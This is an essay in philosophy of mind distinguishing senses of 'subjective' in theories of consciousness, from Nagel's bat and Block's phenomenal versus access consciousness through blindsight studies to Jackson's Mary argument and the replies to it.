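# What "Subjective" Means in Theories of Consciousness: Felt Experience, Cognitive Access, Knowledge from the Inside and Perspectival Facts

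## How one word came to cover several claims

Most philosophers of mind agree that conscious experience is "subjective", and they use the word for whatever sets experience apart from rocks, weather and digestion. They do not all mean the same thing by it, which matters because people on both sides of the debate over whether science can explain consciousness rely on the word in their arguments.

Suppose a woman burns her hand on a hot stove. Some writers who call her pain subjective mean the way it feels, hot and sharp and bad. Others mean her way of knowing about it. She knows she is in pain by being in pain, while the nurse has to go by the blister and the wincing. Others mean that the pain belongs to someone who feels it, in this case the woman. A few mean that "it hurts" states a fact from her point of view but not from the nurse's.

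An ordinary pain seems to fit all of these descriptions, so they are easy to confuse. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Subjectivity* (2017) separates the way a conscious state feels (its qualitative character) from the fact that it feels that way for a subject (its subjective character). Lipman (2023), in *Subjective Facts about Consciousness*, thinks philosophers are too quick to treat subjectivity as a question about who can know what, and he defends the stranger view that some facts are themselves subjective. Levine (2005), in another encyclopedia entry called *Subjectivity*, uses the word more broadly, for what it is like to see a sunset, for first-person awareness of one's own states, and for the fact that one particular body is yours, which no list of objective facts seems to capture.

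The choice of reading affects a theory's basic datum, which is what the theory must accept at the start and then explain, rather than argue for. Chalmers (2004), in *How can we construct a science of consciousness?*, holds that the existence of experiences is a datum for each of us. In his view, a science of music that explained everything about how a listener's ear, brain and behaviour respond to music, but not what hearing it is like, would be seriously incomplete. He acknowledges an opposing camp, who hold that only the functions need explaining. For them, a theory of the burn would only have to explain the woman snatching her hand away, judging that it hurts and saying so. Hutto (2006), in *Turning hard problems on their heads*, argues that theories of consciousness are hard to assess in large part because their advocates do not adequately describe what they hope to explain.

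### Opinions and pains

In everyday speech, "subjective" mostly describes opinions, which is the first sense to set aside. In *How to study consciousness scientifically*, Searle (1998) argues that people confuse two distinctions when they reason that there can be no science of consciousness because science is objective and consciousness is subjective.

One distinction is about claims. "Rembrandt was born in 1606" is objective in what Searle calls the epistemic sense, because people can find out whether it is true regardless of their tastes. "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens" is subjective in that sense. The other distinction is about how things exist. Searle's back pain is subjective in the ontological sense because it exists only as he experiences it, whereas mountains and hydrogen atoms exist whether or not anyone experiences them. Although the pain is ontologically subjective,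 whether he has it is not a matter of opinion. Likewise, a nurse who denies that the burn hurts is wrong about a fact, just as she would be if she denied a fracture.

I think this disposes of the bad argument, as far as it goes.

 

It does not settle which of the four readings applies, though. "Exists only as experienced by me" refers to an experience, an owner and perhaps a standpoint, and Searle sees no need to distinguish them.

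### Nagel's bat

Holders of every one of these readings can trace it to the same sixteen-page paper, *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 1974). Nagel was writing against philosophers who hoped to explain the mind the way chemists had explained water and biologists the gene. These philosophers were physicalists, who hold that everything that exists is physical or is fixed by what is physical. To explain "fixed", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) borrows an image from the philosopher David Lewis. A picture made of dots can be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, and no two such pictures could differ in symmetry without differing in a dot somewhere. Physicalists think the physical world fixes the mind in roughly the way the dots fix the symmetry.

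Nagel holds that an organism has conscious experience just when there is "something it is like to be that organism", and this must be something it is like *for* the organism. Philosophers still argue about what the phrase means, but Nagel explains it as "how it is for the subject himself", with no comparison intended. He calls this the subjective character of experience, and objects that the physicalist analyses of his day leave it out. If pain is defined by its causes and effects, for example, a robot could meet the definition while feeling nothing.

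Nagel then takes bats as his example. He assumes his readers will grant that bats, being mammals, have experiences. Most bats find their way by sonar, which works like no human sense. A person can try to imagine having webbed arms and bad eyesight and spending the day hanging in an attic, but that only yields what it would be like for a *person* to behave as a bat does, and Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat. He says this failure doesn't show that there is no answer. Intelligent Martians might likewise fail to conceive of human experience, and they would be wrong to infer that there was nothing definite to conceive.

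Nagel says that facts about experience "embody a particular point of view". He means a type of point of view, which many individuals can share, and he says he is not talking about experience being private to its owner. One person can often know what another's experience is like, but this gets harder the more the two differ. The difference can be too great even between humans. Nagel says, for example, that he cannot know what experience is like for someone deaf and blind from birth.

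Nagel's bat example became far more famous than the argument it belonged to. In the preface to a fiftieth-anniversary edition, Nagel (2024) calls it "just a subsidiary step" towards his conclusion about the mind and the body. He also credits Timothy Sprigge, who proposed the "something it is like" test in 1971, and B. A. Farrell, who in 1950 asked what it would be like to be a bat.

### Three claims in one paper

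Sundström (2002), in *Nagel's Case Against Physicalism*, examined Nagel's paper to see what he means each time he calls experience subjective or ties it to a point of view. Sundström found three claims. The labels in brackets are only for convenience.

1. It is essential to every experience that there is something it is like to have it (the feel claim).
2. For every type of experience there are, or could be, organisms so different from its owner that they could not understand what it is like (the comprehension claim).
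3. Nobody can observe or apprehend a particular experience from the third person (the observation claim).

The feel claim comes from Nagel's opening pages and the comprehension claim from his discussion of bats and Martians. The observation claim, which is easier to miss, comes from his question of how a Martian looking into his brain could be observing his mental processes. He then asks the same about a human physiologist, who has a human mind like Nagel's, so the problem cannot be only that the observer is too alien. Nagel adds in a footnote that even if someone found a tiny image of the *Mona Lisa* in his brain while he was looking at the painting, they would have no reason to identify it with his experience.

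The example of the burnt hand shows that these claims are distinct. Suppose the nurse once burnt her own hand on a stove. The comprehension claim allows that she understands well enough what the patient is going through, but according to the observation claim she still cannot observe the patient's pain. Under the two claims, a creature that had never felt pain could neither understand the patient's pain nor observe it. The feel claim implies neither limit, because there could be something it is like to be burnt even if every creature could understand it or somehow observe it.

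The observation claim may conflict with Nagel's disclaimer about privacy, and some commentators have found a doctrine of privacy in him despite that disclaimer. Sundström is not convinced that the two contradict each other, since the disclaimer concerns what one person can know or say of another's experience, while the later passage concerns what one can observe.

Nagel's comparison with lightning shows why it is a mistake to swap one claim for another. A Martian without eyes could never grasp how lightning looks to people, but he could still learn that it is an electrical discharge, and perhaps understand it better than people do. The look of the flash helps people identify lightning but is not part of what lightning is, so physicists can set it aside, and they generally make progress by setting such appearances aside. Nagel says that doing the same with experience makes no sense, and he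 asks what would be left of what it was like to be a bat if the bat's point of view were removed.

Sundström saw that this creates a problem for anyone who rests Nagel's case on the comprehension claim alone, as many commentators do. The Martian can't comprehend the look of lightning either, yet lightning reduces to physics. If only the comprehension claim is true, pain might be similar, with a feel that only some creatures can grasp and an underlying nature that anyone can study. To rule this out, what Sundström calls Nagel's official argument also needs the feel claim, which is that the feel is essential to pain, whereas the flash is not essential to lightning.

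Kind (2011), in *Nagel's "What Is It Like to Be a Bat" Argument against Physicalism*, sets the reasoning out in numbered premises. Like Sundström, she includes a separate premise about what is essential to experience. Sundström's essential feature is that there is something it is like, while Kind's is *subjectivity*. But a few lines earlier she uses "subjective" for what can be understood only from a single point of view, so the word can shift from one claim to another even in a careful reconstruction.

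The observation claim belongs to a different argument, which Sundström calls unofficial because Nagel barely hints at it. One way to spell it out is that a physical account can cover only what different observers can access, and they cannot access an experience, so no physical account can cover it. Sundström finds something close to this in a 1998 paper where Nagel appeals to zombies instead of bats and Martians. Zombies are imagined beings that match any given physical description but have no inner life.

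In 1974, Nagel wrote that physicalism is a position "we cannot understand", because nobody has any conception of how it might be true. He compared physicalists to a pre-Socratic philosopher announcing that matter is energy. He did not conclude that physicalism is false, although, as Kind points out, most philosophers assume that the argument would show more than Nagel claimed if it worked. In the 2024 preface, he corrected another misreading, explaining that he meant science needs ideas beyond those of the physical sciences, not that consciousness lies beyond science altogether. In the second essay of that edition, he guesses that a conscious state and its brain state are aspects of one thing for which nobody yet has a concept.

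Later readings take up different parts of Nagel's discussion. The feel claim leads to the idea of phenomenal consciousness, which Ned Block later distinguished from the availability of information for reasoning and action. Those who stress givenness start from the word "for" in "something it is like for the organism". The comprehension and observation claims concern knowledge from the inside in different ways. Lipman takes the remark about facts that embody a point of view more literally than most and rebuilds Nagel's argument around it.

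### How well physicalists can reply

Sundström thinks physicalists can respond to the observation claim by denying it. If experiences are brain states, a surgeon who looks at the right part of the woman's brain is looking at her pain, whether or not he realises it, as someone can look at liquid iron without knowing what it is. The surgeon will not see anything hot or sharp, but he need not, just as a text about pink pigs need not be pink. This reply is enough to answer the unofficial argument because it shows that Nagel has given physicalists no reason to accept a claim they would reject anyway, though it does not show that the pain is a brain state.

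Searle agrees that nobody else can observe his conscious states, but he denies that this keeps scientists from studying them, since nobody can observe electrons or the Big Bang either. The parallel is imperfect, because nobody observes an electron while exactly one person feels a given burn, but it still counts against the idea that science can deal only with what people can observe.

The comprehension claim needs more argument. Sundström suggests that what an experience is like depends entirely on what it is an experience *of*. Seeing green differs from seeing yellow because green differs from yellow, and it is hard to think of a difference in the feel without a difference in what one sees. An obvious objection is that people can perceive the same shape by sight and by touch, and the two experiences are nothing alike. Sundström replies that people also see colours and feel pressure, so the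 two experiences are never of exactly the same things.

If Sundström is right, zoologists who worked out everything that a bat's experiences represent would have all the materials for understanding what it is like to be a bat. They still could not put themselves into the bat's state of mind, but people can completely describe how leopards run without being able to run like them. The argument depends heavily on the principle about content, which Sundström offers as plausible but does not claim to have proved. His examples are colours and shapes. The burn seems harder to account for, because a defender of the principle has to hold that its awfulness is a matter of what the pain represents, presumably damage to the hand.

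Nagasawa, in *Thomas vs. Thomas*, also denies that our ignorance about bats threatens physicalism. Thomas Aquinas argued that God can be omnipotent even if he fails to do something that is not a genuine task, and Nagasawa adapts this principle to Nagel's demand on physicalists. Gorman, in *Nagasawa vs. Nagel*, replies that Nagasawa's criticism of Nagel fails once we distinguish between different kinds of pseudo-task and different kinds of omnipotence claim.

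Sundström thinks physicalists have the least to offer on the remaining claim, the feel claim. He sets aside whether the feel is essential and asks what makes experiences feel like anything at all. Being of something doesn't seem to be enough, because a long-standing admiration for a friend is also of something, and most of the time there is nothing it is like to have it. Perceiving something doesn't seem to be enough either. People with blindsight, who deny seeing anything in part of their visual field after brain damage, can guess remarkably well what is there, so they perceive things with apparently no feel. And an experience doesn't seem to have to represent much at once, since there is something it is like to see a plain blue expanse.

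The suggestion Sundström takes most seriously is that the content of an experience is available for thought and action with hardly any effort from the person having it. He raises two cases against this. In the first, someone absorbed in work hears the faint buzz of a refrigerator. There is something it is like to hear it, but the person has to turn their attention to the buzz to make any use of it, which takes a little effort or prompting. A physicalist who wants to count the buzz therefore has to allow for a little effort. The second case is the same person's belief, unconsidered until this moment, that there is a cup somewhere in the building. Calling it to mind also takes only a little effort, but there was nothing it was like to have that belief a minute ago. A standard loose enough to include the buzz therefore includes the belief as well. Sundström thinks one may reasonably doubt that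 the line can be drawn, though he does not claim that nobody could ever draw it.

He finds it surprising that physicalists can say more about what a given experience is like than about why it is like anything, and he has no explanation for this. Part of the explanation may lie in the principle he used against the comprehension claim. A physicalist can use that principle to explain why seeing green is unlike seeing yellow, assuming there is something it is like to see either.

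## Subjective as felt: phenomenal consciousness set apart from access

Sundström's most promising suggestion for physicalists was that an experience feels like something because its content is readily available for thought and action. Block (1995) argues in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* that many people accept such suggestions too easily because they use "consciousness" both for the feel of an experience and for the availability of its content. They can therefore mistake a theory of availability for a theory of feeling.

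Block calls consciousness a "mongrel" concept and compares the trouble it causes to that faced by seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence, who had a single expression, roughly "degree of heat", for both heat and temperature. Source A came out hotter than source B when they tested whether each could melt paraffin, but B came out hotter when they measured how much ice each could melt in a given time. Two referees of Block's paper gave his view some support by disagreeing about the word. One thought access deserved the name "consciousness", and the other couldn't see why anyone would call access consciousness at all.

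### Pointing at experience

Block uses "phenomenal consciousness" to mean experience, the "something it is like" that Nagel wrote about. He admits that he cannot define it without circularity and says that all one can do is point to it. This doesn't embarrass him, because philosophers have a poor record of defining anything in simpler terms.

Block identifies phenomenal consciousness through rough synonyms, such as "experience" and "what it is like", and through examples. People have phenomenally conscious states when they see, hear, smell, taste and have pains, and he would add thoughts, desires and emotions. He also uses a puzzle. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that the basis of experience is brain cells oscillating in step, at 35 to 75 cycles a second. Block asks why oscillations at that rate should go with any experience, and why 110 cycles a second would not do as well,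 and he says nobody has any idea. Phenomenal consciousness is whatever raises this puzzle. Reasoning doesn't raise it, since researchers can at least see how their present approaches might lead to an account of reasoning.

A description meant to pick out phenomenal consciousness may also fit access. Searle once described consciousness as the states of awareness that begin when a person wakes and last until dreamless sleep or a coma. Block objects that access normally comes and goes at the same times, so the description fits both. Negative examples can make the target clearer. Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, counts sensory experiences, vivid emotions and dreams as phenomenally conscious, but not the release of growth hormone, dispositional knowledge or standing intentions. He thinks such examples let people agree on what they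 are talking about before they agree on whether it is private, non-physical or beyond explanation.

Pointing to experience does not show that it is anything more than information processing. Block believes that it is, but he says he is assuming this and that it is the controversial part of his view. Rosenthal and Weisberg, in *Concepts and Definitions of Consciousness*, call a concept of a conscious state "scrutable" if it allows an informative explanation in other terms, and "inscrutable" if it rules one out. Pointing does not settle which kind of concept Block has. He grants in a footnote that the scientific nature of experience may turn out to have something to do with information processing.

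### Access, and what "poised" means

A state is access conscious, on Block's definition, if being in it makes its content poised for use

1. as a premise in reasoning,
2. in the rational control of action, and
3. in the rational control of speech.

The woman with the burnt hand can infer that the stove is on, run her hand under the tap and tell the nurse where it hurts, so her pain is access conscious as well as felt. Meeting all three conditions is enough for access consciousness, but Block thinks the speech condition isn't necessary, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees and other animals without language have access-conscious states. In practice, what people can report is still often the best guide to whether a state is access conscious.

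"Poised" means "ready and waiting". In *In Praise of Poise*, Stoljar illustrates what the word adds with a Tintin book on the floor beside him. Because he sees the book, he is disposed to reach for it if he wants it and to say it is there if someone asks. Almost any belief, intention or perception brings dispositions like these, so if they were enough for access consciousness, almost every mental state would be access conscious. To be poised to reach for the book, he must be on the verge of reaching for it, and merely seeing it is not enough for that.

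Block soon gave up this definition. According to Stoljar, one reason was Tyler Burge's example of someone who pictures a rainy night in Salisbury while also thinking unconsciously about philosophy. He could bring the philosophical thoughts to consciousness at any moment and use them however he liked. Thoughts can therefore be poised for use without being conscious in any sense. Anthony Atkinson and Martin Davies raised a related worry. If a pain is poised to guide what someone does, something about the pain should explain why, and they thought the natural explanation was that the pain is felt. Feeling and access would then be distinct but closely related, and conflating them would be a smaller mistake than Block supposed.

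He redefined an access-conscious content as one that the mind broadcasts widely for free use in controlling thought and action. Stoljar doubts that this helps. The thoughts in Burge's example could also be available for free use, and they must be doing something, since people who have worked on a problem for weeks sometimes suddenly think of the answer. Stoljar would keep "poised" and add attention, so that a state is access conscious if it is poised for rational use *because* the person is attending to its content. Burge's thinker is attending to Salisbury, so his philosophical thoughts are not access conscious. Attention also gives Atkinson and Davies a way to explain why a pain is poised without appealing to how it feels. That wouldn't help if attention were itself a kind of feeling, but Stoljar holds that attending to something feels like something only when the underlying state, such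 as seeing it, already does.

### How the notions differ

Block thinks a state is phenomenally conscious because of how it feels, and access conscious because of what it represents, since only states that represent something can be used in reasoning. Many experiences both feel a certain way and represent something. For example, someone might glimpse something overhead, with no impression of its shape or colour, and hear something overhead at the same moment. Both experiences represent a thing as overhead, but they feel entirely different.

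Access also depends on what the rest of the mind does with a content. In a model that Block borrows from the psychologist Daniel Schacter, information becomes accessible when it reaches an "Executive System" that controls reasoning and action. Examining only the part of the brain where a content arose could not show that it was accessible. Block's account leaves open the possibility that an experience depends on a single part.

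The last difference he lists is that some types of state are phenomenally conscious by nature. Every pain, for example, must feel like pain. But a thought that is accessible now may not be later, just as his car is accessible to him until his wife takes it.

Block separates two further things from experience. The first is *monitoring consciousness*, the awareness of one's own mental states, which some philosophers describe as inner scanning and others as a thought that one is in the state. The thought must come without observation or inference, so a man who works out from his own shouting that he is angry is not consciously angry in this sense. Block accepts monitoring as a kind of consciousness but denies that it is experience, because ordinary laptops can scan their own states and, he assumes, feel nothing.

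*Self-consciousness* is having a concept of oneself and being able to use it in thinking about oneself. Experimenters have tested primates for it by painting spots on their foreheads and ears under anaesthetic and letting them look in a mirror when they wake. Chimpanzees between seven and fifteen years old usually try to wipe the spots off. Monkeys don't, and human babies do nothing similar until the second half of their second year. Block says that even if monkeys have no self-consciousness, nobody should deny that they feel pain.

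### Blindsight and the misplaced function

The people with blindsight whom Sundström mentioned have damage to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain. When an experimenter flashes something in the blind part of their visual field and tells them to guess, some can reliably say whether a grating is horizontal or vertical, or whether a letter is an X or an O. They can shape their hands to grasp an object they say they cannot see.

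They do not make use of this information unprompted. The psychologist Anthony Marcel remarked that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind field. (He was taking some licence, as Block notes, since patients probably perceive shapes there too poorly to pick out a glass.) Several writers drew a conclusion about what consciousness is for, and their reasoning goes roughly like this:

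1. The patient is not conscious of the glass.
2. The patient's brain has information about the glass, but the patient does not use it in reasoning, speech or deliberate action.
3. So the function of consciousness is to make such information available for these uses.

The argument is correct but uninteresting if "conscious" means access conscious, since information that never reaches the systems for reasoning and control cannot guide them. If "conscious" means phenomenally conscious, the conclusion is that the *feel* of seeing makes information available, and the premises don't support that. The patient lacks access as well as feeling, and the missing access is enough to explain why he doesn't reach. Block charges that people accept the argument because it is plainly right about access, and then attribute the function to feeling.

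He objects that people who confuse feeling with access never see that they have to choose between explanations. Patients may lack access because they lack feeling, or lack feeling because they lack access, or something else may account for both. He does not say the conclusion is false.

Block finds the same confusion in Searle's argument about epilepsy. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield had described patients who kept walking, driving or playing the piano during a seizure, but mechanically. Searle took them to be totally unconscious, and inferred that consciousness makes behaviour flexible and creative. Block asks whether a patient walking through a crowd doesn't *see* the people he avoids. The patient's thinking is plainly impaired, but nobody has given any reason to believe he feels less.

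### The superblindsighter

To show that these are two notions, Block imagines a case of access without feeling, in which a blindsight patient learns to prompt himself. Facts about the blind field just pop into his thoughts, the way some people just know what time it is. He says he knows there is a horizontal line there but doesn't see it, and he contrasts this with seeing a line elsewhere in his visual field. Real blindsight isn't such a case, because the patient cannot reason from the fact that there is an X in front of him until he has heard himself guess it.

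There may be something it is like for this "superblindsighter" to *think* that there is a line, but Block is talking about the state of his visual system that gives rise to the thought. The man can use the content of that state in reasoning, action and speech, yet there is nothing it is like for him to be in it.

Apparently there are no superblindsighters. Block followed up several reports of trained patients who sounded a little like superblindsighters, and none of the reports held up. He takes this as a sign that feeling and access are closely related, and perhaps even the same thing in practice, although we can conceive of them separately. He thinks the case for feeling without access is stronger, as when someone hears a drill for a while before noticing it.

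### Whether the patients see faintly after all

Block explicitly assumed that real patients were right when they said they experienced nothing in the blind field. Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that these patients do see consciously, but so poorly, and in a way so unlike ordinary sight, that they don't report it as seeing.

His argument relies on signal detection theory, a mathematical model of how people judge whether they have perceived something. The senses respond with varying strength even when nothing is there, so responses to nothing and responses to a faint stimulus form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the person's sensitivity, *d′*. To answer "Did you see anything?", the person also needs a criterion, *c*, the strength a response must reach before they say yes. A criterion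 of 0 lies midway between the curves, and a higher one means more reluctance to say yes.

By the standard equations, an observer whose *d′* and *c* are both 2 will deny seeing about 84 per cent of the stimuli that appear. But if each stimulus appears in one of two time intervals and she has to say which, she will be right about 92 per cent of the time, because she only needs to pick the interval with the stronger response. Her results would look much like blindsight, although nothing in the model implies that her perception is unconscious. This difficulty had already come up in Phillips and Block's debate about unconscious perception, and critics had used it to cast doubt on much early work on the subject.

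GY, the most studied patient, lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident when he was eight. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that his criterion was about 2 when he had to say whether a stimulus was there, and about 0 when he had to choose which of two intervals contained it. With moving stimuli, this difference in criterion could explain why he did so much better at choosing. With stationary stimuli, he also seemed more *sensitive* when choosing, and many researchers concluded that his guesses drew on information that never reached awareness. Phillips prefers an explanation that Azzopardi and Cowey later proposed. If GY's criterion varies from trial to trial, his yes-or-no answers will make him look less sensitive than he is.

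In another experiment, Persaud and Cowey asked GY to say where a striped patch had *not* appeared, when it could be in the upper or lower quarter of his visual field on one side. As the contrast increased, he improved on his sighted side but made more mistakes on his blind side. At high contrast on his blind side, he chose the patch's actual location 62 per cent of the time, almost as often as when told to choose it (64 per cent). Persaud and Cowey concluded that he was not processing the patch consciously, because otherwise he would have known to avoid it. Phillips replies that GY might have been choosing the location with the stronger signal and switching to the other only when he judged that he had seen the patch. If his criterion for seeing was high, he would make the same mistakes. This is a conjecture about GY's strategy, and the results are compatible with both accounts.

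Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, answer that response criteria can explain some of these studies but may not work well for several key findings taken together. They accept that some patients keep some awareness of some stimuli. In other cases, they say, awareness is clearly poorer than the patient's visual sensitivity, and they think this relative gap makes blindsight interesting. Patients' own reports are of limited help. *Visual experience and blindsight*, a review of the methods, notes that remarks in the literature about patients' remaining experience are often contradictory.

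Block's diagnosis of the fallacy would hold even if Phillips were right. If the patients do feel something, they lack access rather than feeling, and blindsight is no evidence about what feeling is for. The superblindsighter case is more vulnerable to Phillips's objection, because it relies on the superblindsighter's word that he doesn't see the line. He too might see it faintly but apply a strict standard for what to call seeing.

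### Two early objections

Dennett (1995), in *The path not taken*, published alongside Block's paper, would not take the superblindsighter's word. He thinks Block has inflated differences of degree, in how rich a content is and how much influence it has, into a difference of kind. In his blind field the superblindsighter knows only that there is an X, whereas in his sighted field he also sees its size, colour and typeface, which in Dennett's view explains why he finds the two cases different. Dennett proposes a fairer test, with equally rich contents. Suppose the man knew at a glance that the X in his blind field was bright orange, in Times Roman italic, two inches high, on a blue-green background with a grey smudge near the middle. If he then denied having any visual experience, Dennett would wonder what had gone wrong with him.

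Block replies that an experience can carry very little information. Some legally blind people can distinguish only a few degrees of light and dark, much as anyone can with their eyes shut, and there is certainly something it is like to see this way. Blindsight can carry more information. One patient, DB, had sharper vision in parts of his blind field, under some conditions, than in his sighted field.

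I think this defeats the idea that feeling is just richness of content, but it leaves open the idea that feeling is a matter of influence. A person with her eyes shut can easily report the dim light and reason about it, while a patient with blindsight cannot do this with what he guesses. In a footnote, Block grades access as poor in real blindsight, medium in superblindsight and high in ordinary sight. He accepts that functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, could identify feeling with high-grade access. They could then agree that the superblindsighter has access without feeling, and explain that he doesn't have enough access.

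Harman (1995), in *Phenomenal fallacies and conflations*, denies that there can be consciousness without access at all, because every experience belongs to somebody. A person's body may represent the acidity of her stomach in order to digest her lunch, but she doesn't experience that, because a subsystem has access to it and she does not. Harman concludes that all consciousness is trivially access consciousness, and that the real questions are what a self is and what counts as access to it. This is hard to deny if having access to an experience just means experiencing it, which is how he uses the word. Block uses "access" to mean that an experience's content is poised for reasoning and control. Getting from Harman's sense to Block's would require the further premise that a self is essentially a reasoner, which Harman mentions only as one theory of the self among others.

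### Is "phenomenal consciousness" itself a mongrel?

Austen Clark (2001), in *Phenomenal consciousness so-called*, makes Block's sort of complaint about Block's own term, "phenomenal consciousness". He thinks the term has an epistemic sense, concerning knowledge, and a non-epistemic sense, and that confusing them helps to make the subject seem so mysterious. In his view the states it names are "a ragtag lot" of differing complexity, not one elemental kind.

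In the example of the burnt hand, "there is something it is like for her" could mean only that the burn feels hot and sharp. It could also mean that she is aware of the feeling and knows what it is like, which seems to be a further accomplishment. A newborn baby might have the feeling without the knowledge. If a scientist explained the feeling, someone who was really asking about the knowledge might complain that she had left out "what it is like".

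One reply is that nobody can have the feeling without the knowledge. In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, Shabasson (2024) separates an experiential state from the subject's awareness of it, but quotes Chalmers as holding that to have an experience is already to be in some intimate epistemic contact with it. If Chalmers is right, the ambiguity would do little harm, because both senses of "subjective" would apply to the same states. But the reply is awkward for Block, who insists that a creature can feel pain without monitoring its own mental states. He would have to say that the contact is something less than monitoring.

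Going back to pointing at examples works better. Schwitzgebel's examples include dreams and vivid emotions, and they don't assume that anyone has special knowledge of these states. They can therefore pick out the non-epistemic sense and leave the knowledge for separate study. Clark could still say that the examples share nothing but the label, and pointing cannot rule that out. But that would be a fact about the states, and the term could still be unambiguous. Block likewise thinks reflection can show whether a concept is a mongrel, but that people have to investigate whether it picks out a single natural kind or a mixture like dirt.

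## Subjective as known from the inside

The woman who burnt her hand knows that it hurts without looking at it, while the nurse has to look. Some philosophers call experience subjective because the person who has it knows about it in this distinctive way. This is the epistemic sense that Clark found mixed together with others in the phrase "what it is like".

People who draw the contrast may be making one of several claims. The strongest is that pain is private, so only the woman can know about it. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, since the nurse clearly knows that a fresh burn hurts. Nagel said he did not mean this. A weaker claim is that the woman is aware of her pain directly, in a way nobody else can be.

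A claim of authority goes further, because it implies that people cannot be wrong about their own current mental states. If an afterimage seems red to someone, it is hard to make sense of telling him that it is really green. Shabasson finds this intuition appealing but doesn't trust it, citing evidence that people are sometimes mistaken about these states in surprising ways.

Acquaintance, in Bertrand Russell's sense, is direct awareness of a thing rather than knowledge of truths about it. Someone who says a woman is acquainted with her pain is describing the kind of knowledge she has, not how reliable it is or who else could have it. Some knowledge may also require experience, so that nobody can know what a burn feels like without having felt one or something close to it.

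Some of these claims can be true without the others. A nurse who once burnt her own hand has the experience she needs to know what burns feel like, but she is not directly aware of her patient's pain. With a perfect brain scanner, she might learn of every pain the patient had. The pain would then no longer be private, but the patient would still know of it in the same way as before. Direct awareness also does not guarantee authority. A blindfolded man who expects a hot iron and gets an ice cube may briefly mistake the cold he feels for burning.

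### Looking at a brain state and being in one

Lycan (2002), in *The Plurality of Consciousness*, also thinks philosophers should take such problems one at a time. He is a physicalist and argues that physicalists should expect people to know their own experiences in a peculiar way.

On Lycan's account, introspection works much like perception directed inwards. Something in the brain scans the person's mental states, which he takes to be neural events, and represents them using concepts that no other faculty uses. Perceiving one event in two ways can produce quite different impressions. Seeing something happen may be nothing like hearing it, and the blind men in the fable each touch the same elephant without realising it. Likewise, introspecting a neural event is "not a bit like" watching it from outside with mirrors. The surgeon studying the woman's brain is not in the state he observes,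 so he has no reason to expect his observations to resemble her pain. This difference would exist even if the pain were a neural event, so it is not evidence that the pain is anything else.

Lycan's evidence for the scanner is that people can direct their introspection at will. When asked, they can easily and precisely attend to a patch of red, then to their left elbow, then to whatever they can smell, and he says this feels like scanning rather than thinking. This is some reason to believe in an internal monitor, but not to believe that it has special concepts, and his explanation depends mostly on those concepts.

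Critics object that a scanner could not explain why pain feels like anything. Lycan agrees and says he never meant it to. He has a separate theory of how experiences feel, which, much like Sundström's, appeals to what they represent. He intends the scanner account to explain how a purely physical creature could know its own states from the inside. That answers someone who thinks no physical creature could, but it doesn't show that human pains are neural events.

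### Mary leaves the room

In 1982, Frank Jackson gave the best-known argument from knowledge against physicalism. He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, studying the world through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky, and then she leaves the room and sees something red.

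Crane, in *The knowledge argument is an argument about knowledge*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. In the room, Mary knows all the physical facts about seeing red.
2. Once she is outside and sees a red thing, she learns something new.
3. What she learns is a fact.

So not all facts are physical facts. "Physical" is meant broadly here, and covers everything in a completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology.

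The idea is older than Mary. In 1925, C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who knew the exact structure of ammonia but could not predict its smell. Two years later, Russell wrote that a blind man could know the whole of physics and still not know things that a sighted man knows. Knut Nordby, a real scientist somewhat like Mary, specialised in colour vision and was completely colour-blind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, 82 per cent of participants in one survey said that Mary, while still in the room, would not know what it is like to see red. This suggests that philosophers did not invent the intuition, though it cannot show that it is correct.

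Daniel Dennett denies that Mary would learn anything new when she first saw colour. He thinks that someone who really knew all the physical facts could work out how colours look, and that Mary would not be fooled if her captors showed her a blue banana. The banana example is weak evidence for his view, because Mary might recognise blue by combining what she had learnt in the room with what she now saw, and so would still have needed to see it. Dennett also makes the stronger claim that she could have imagined blue beforehand. But it seems that a creature with no eyes could learn the same physics, and it is hard to believe that this would enable it to imagine blue.

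Jackson later became a physicalist. In 1982 he had held that the feel of an experience is non-physical and has no effects. He came to think that nobody could know about such a feel, since it could play no part in causing anyone's beliefs about it, and concluded that something must be wrong with his argument. He eventually denied that Mary learns anything about the world. In his later view, her experience represents a property that nothing has, just as some people have beliefs about fairies. Crane replies that the argument needs to work for only one kind of experience. Even if colours are illusory, Jackson would have to say the same about pain, which Crane finds barely credible.

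### An ability or an acquaintance

Most physicalists accept that Mary learns something, but David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow deny that what she learns is a fact. On their view, she gains the ability to recognise red, imagine it and remember seeing it, and knowing what it is like to see red consists in having such abilities. Mary need not discover any fact that physics leaves out, just as a person can learn to ride a bicycle without discovering any fact that the physics of bicycles leaves out.

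Earl Conee offers two cases against this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. In the first, a person who cannot imagine colours is staring at something green. She seems to know what it is like to see green while she looks at it, so being able to imagine a colour isn't necessary for knowing what it is like to see it. In the second, Martha has never seen cherry red but is very good at visualising shades between ones she has seen. When someone tells her that cherry red is midway between burgundy and fire red, she becomes able to imagine it, but she doesn't know what it is like to see it until she actually imagines it. The ability to imagine a colour is therefore not sufficient for this knowledge either.

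The two cases count most directly against Nemirow, who equates the knowledge with knowing how to imagine the experience. Lewis appeals to other abilities as well, so he could say that the person staring at green knows what the experience is like because she can recognise it. But this explanation is odd, since she can presumably recognise the experience because she knows what it is like, not the other way round.

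Crane makes a more direct objection in *Subjective knowledge*. When Mary sees her first tomato, she can say "Red looks like this", which would be false if somebody had painted the tomato blue. As Brian Loar noticed, she can also reason with the sentence, for example that if this is how red looks, then dogs either see it the same way or do not. Something that can be true or false, and that can serve as a premise, is a possible piece of factual knowledge. Mary may gain abilities as well, but Lewis and Nemirow's view requires that she gain only abilities.

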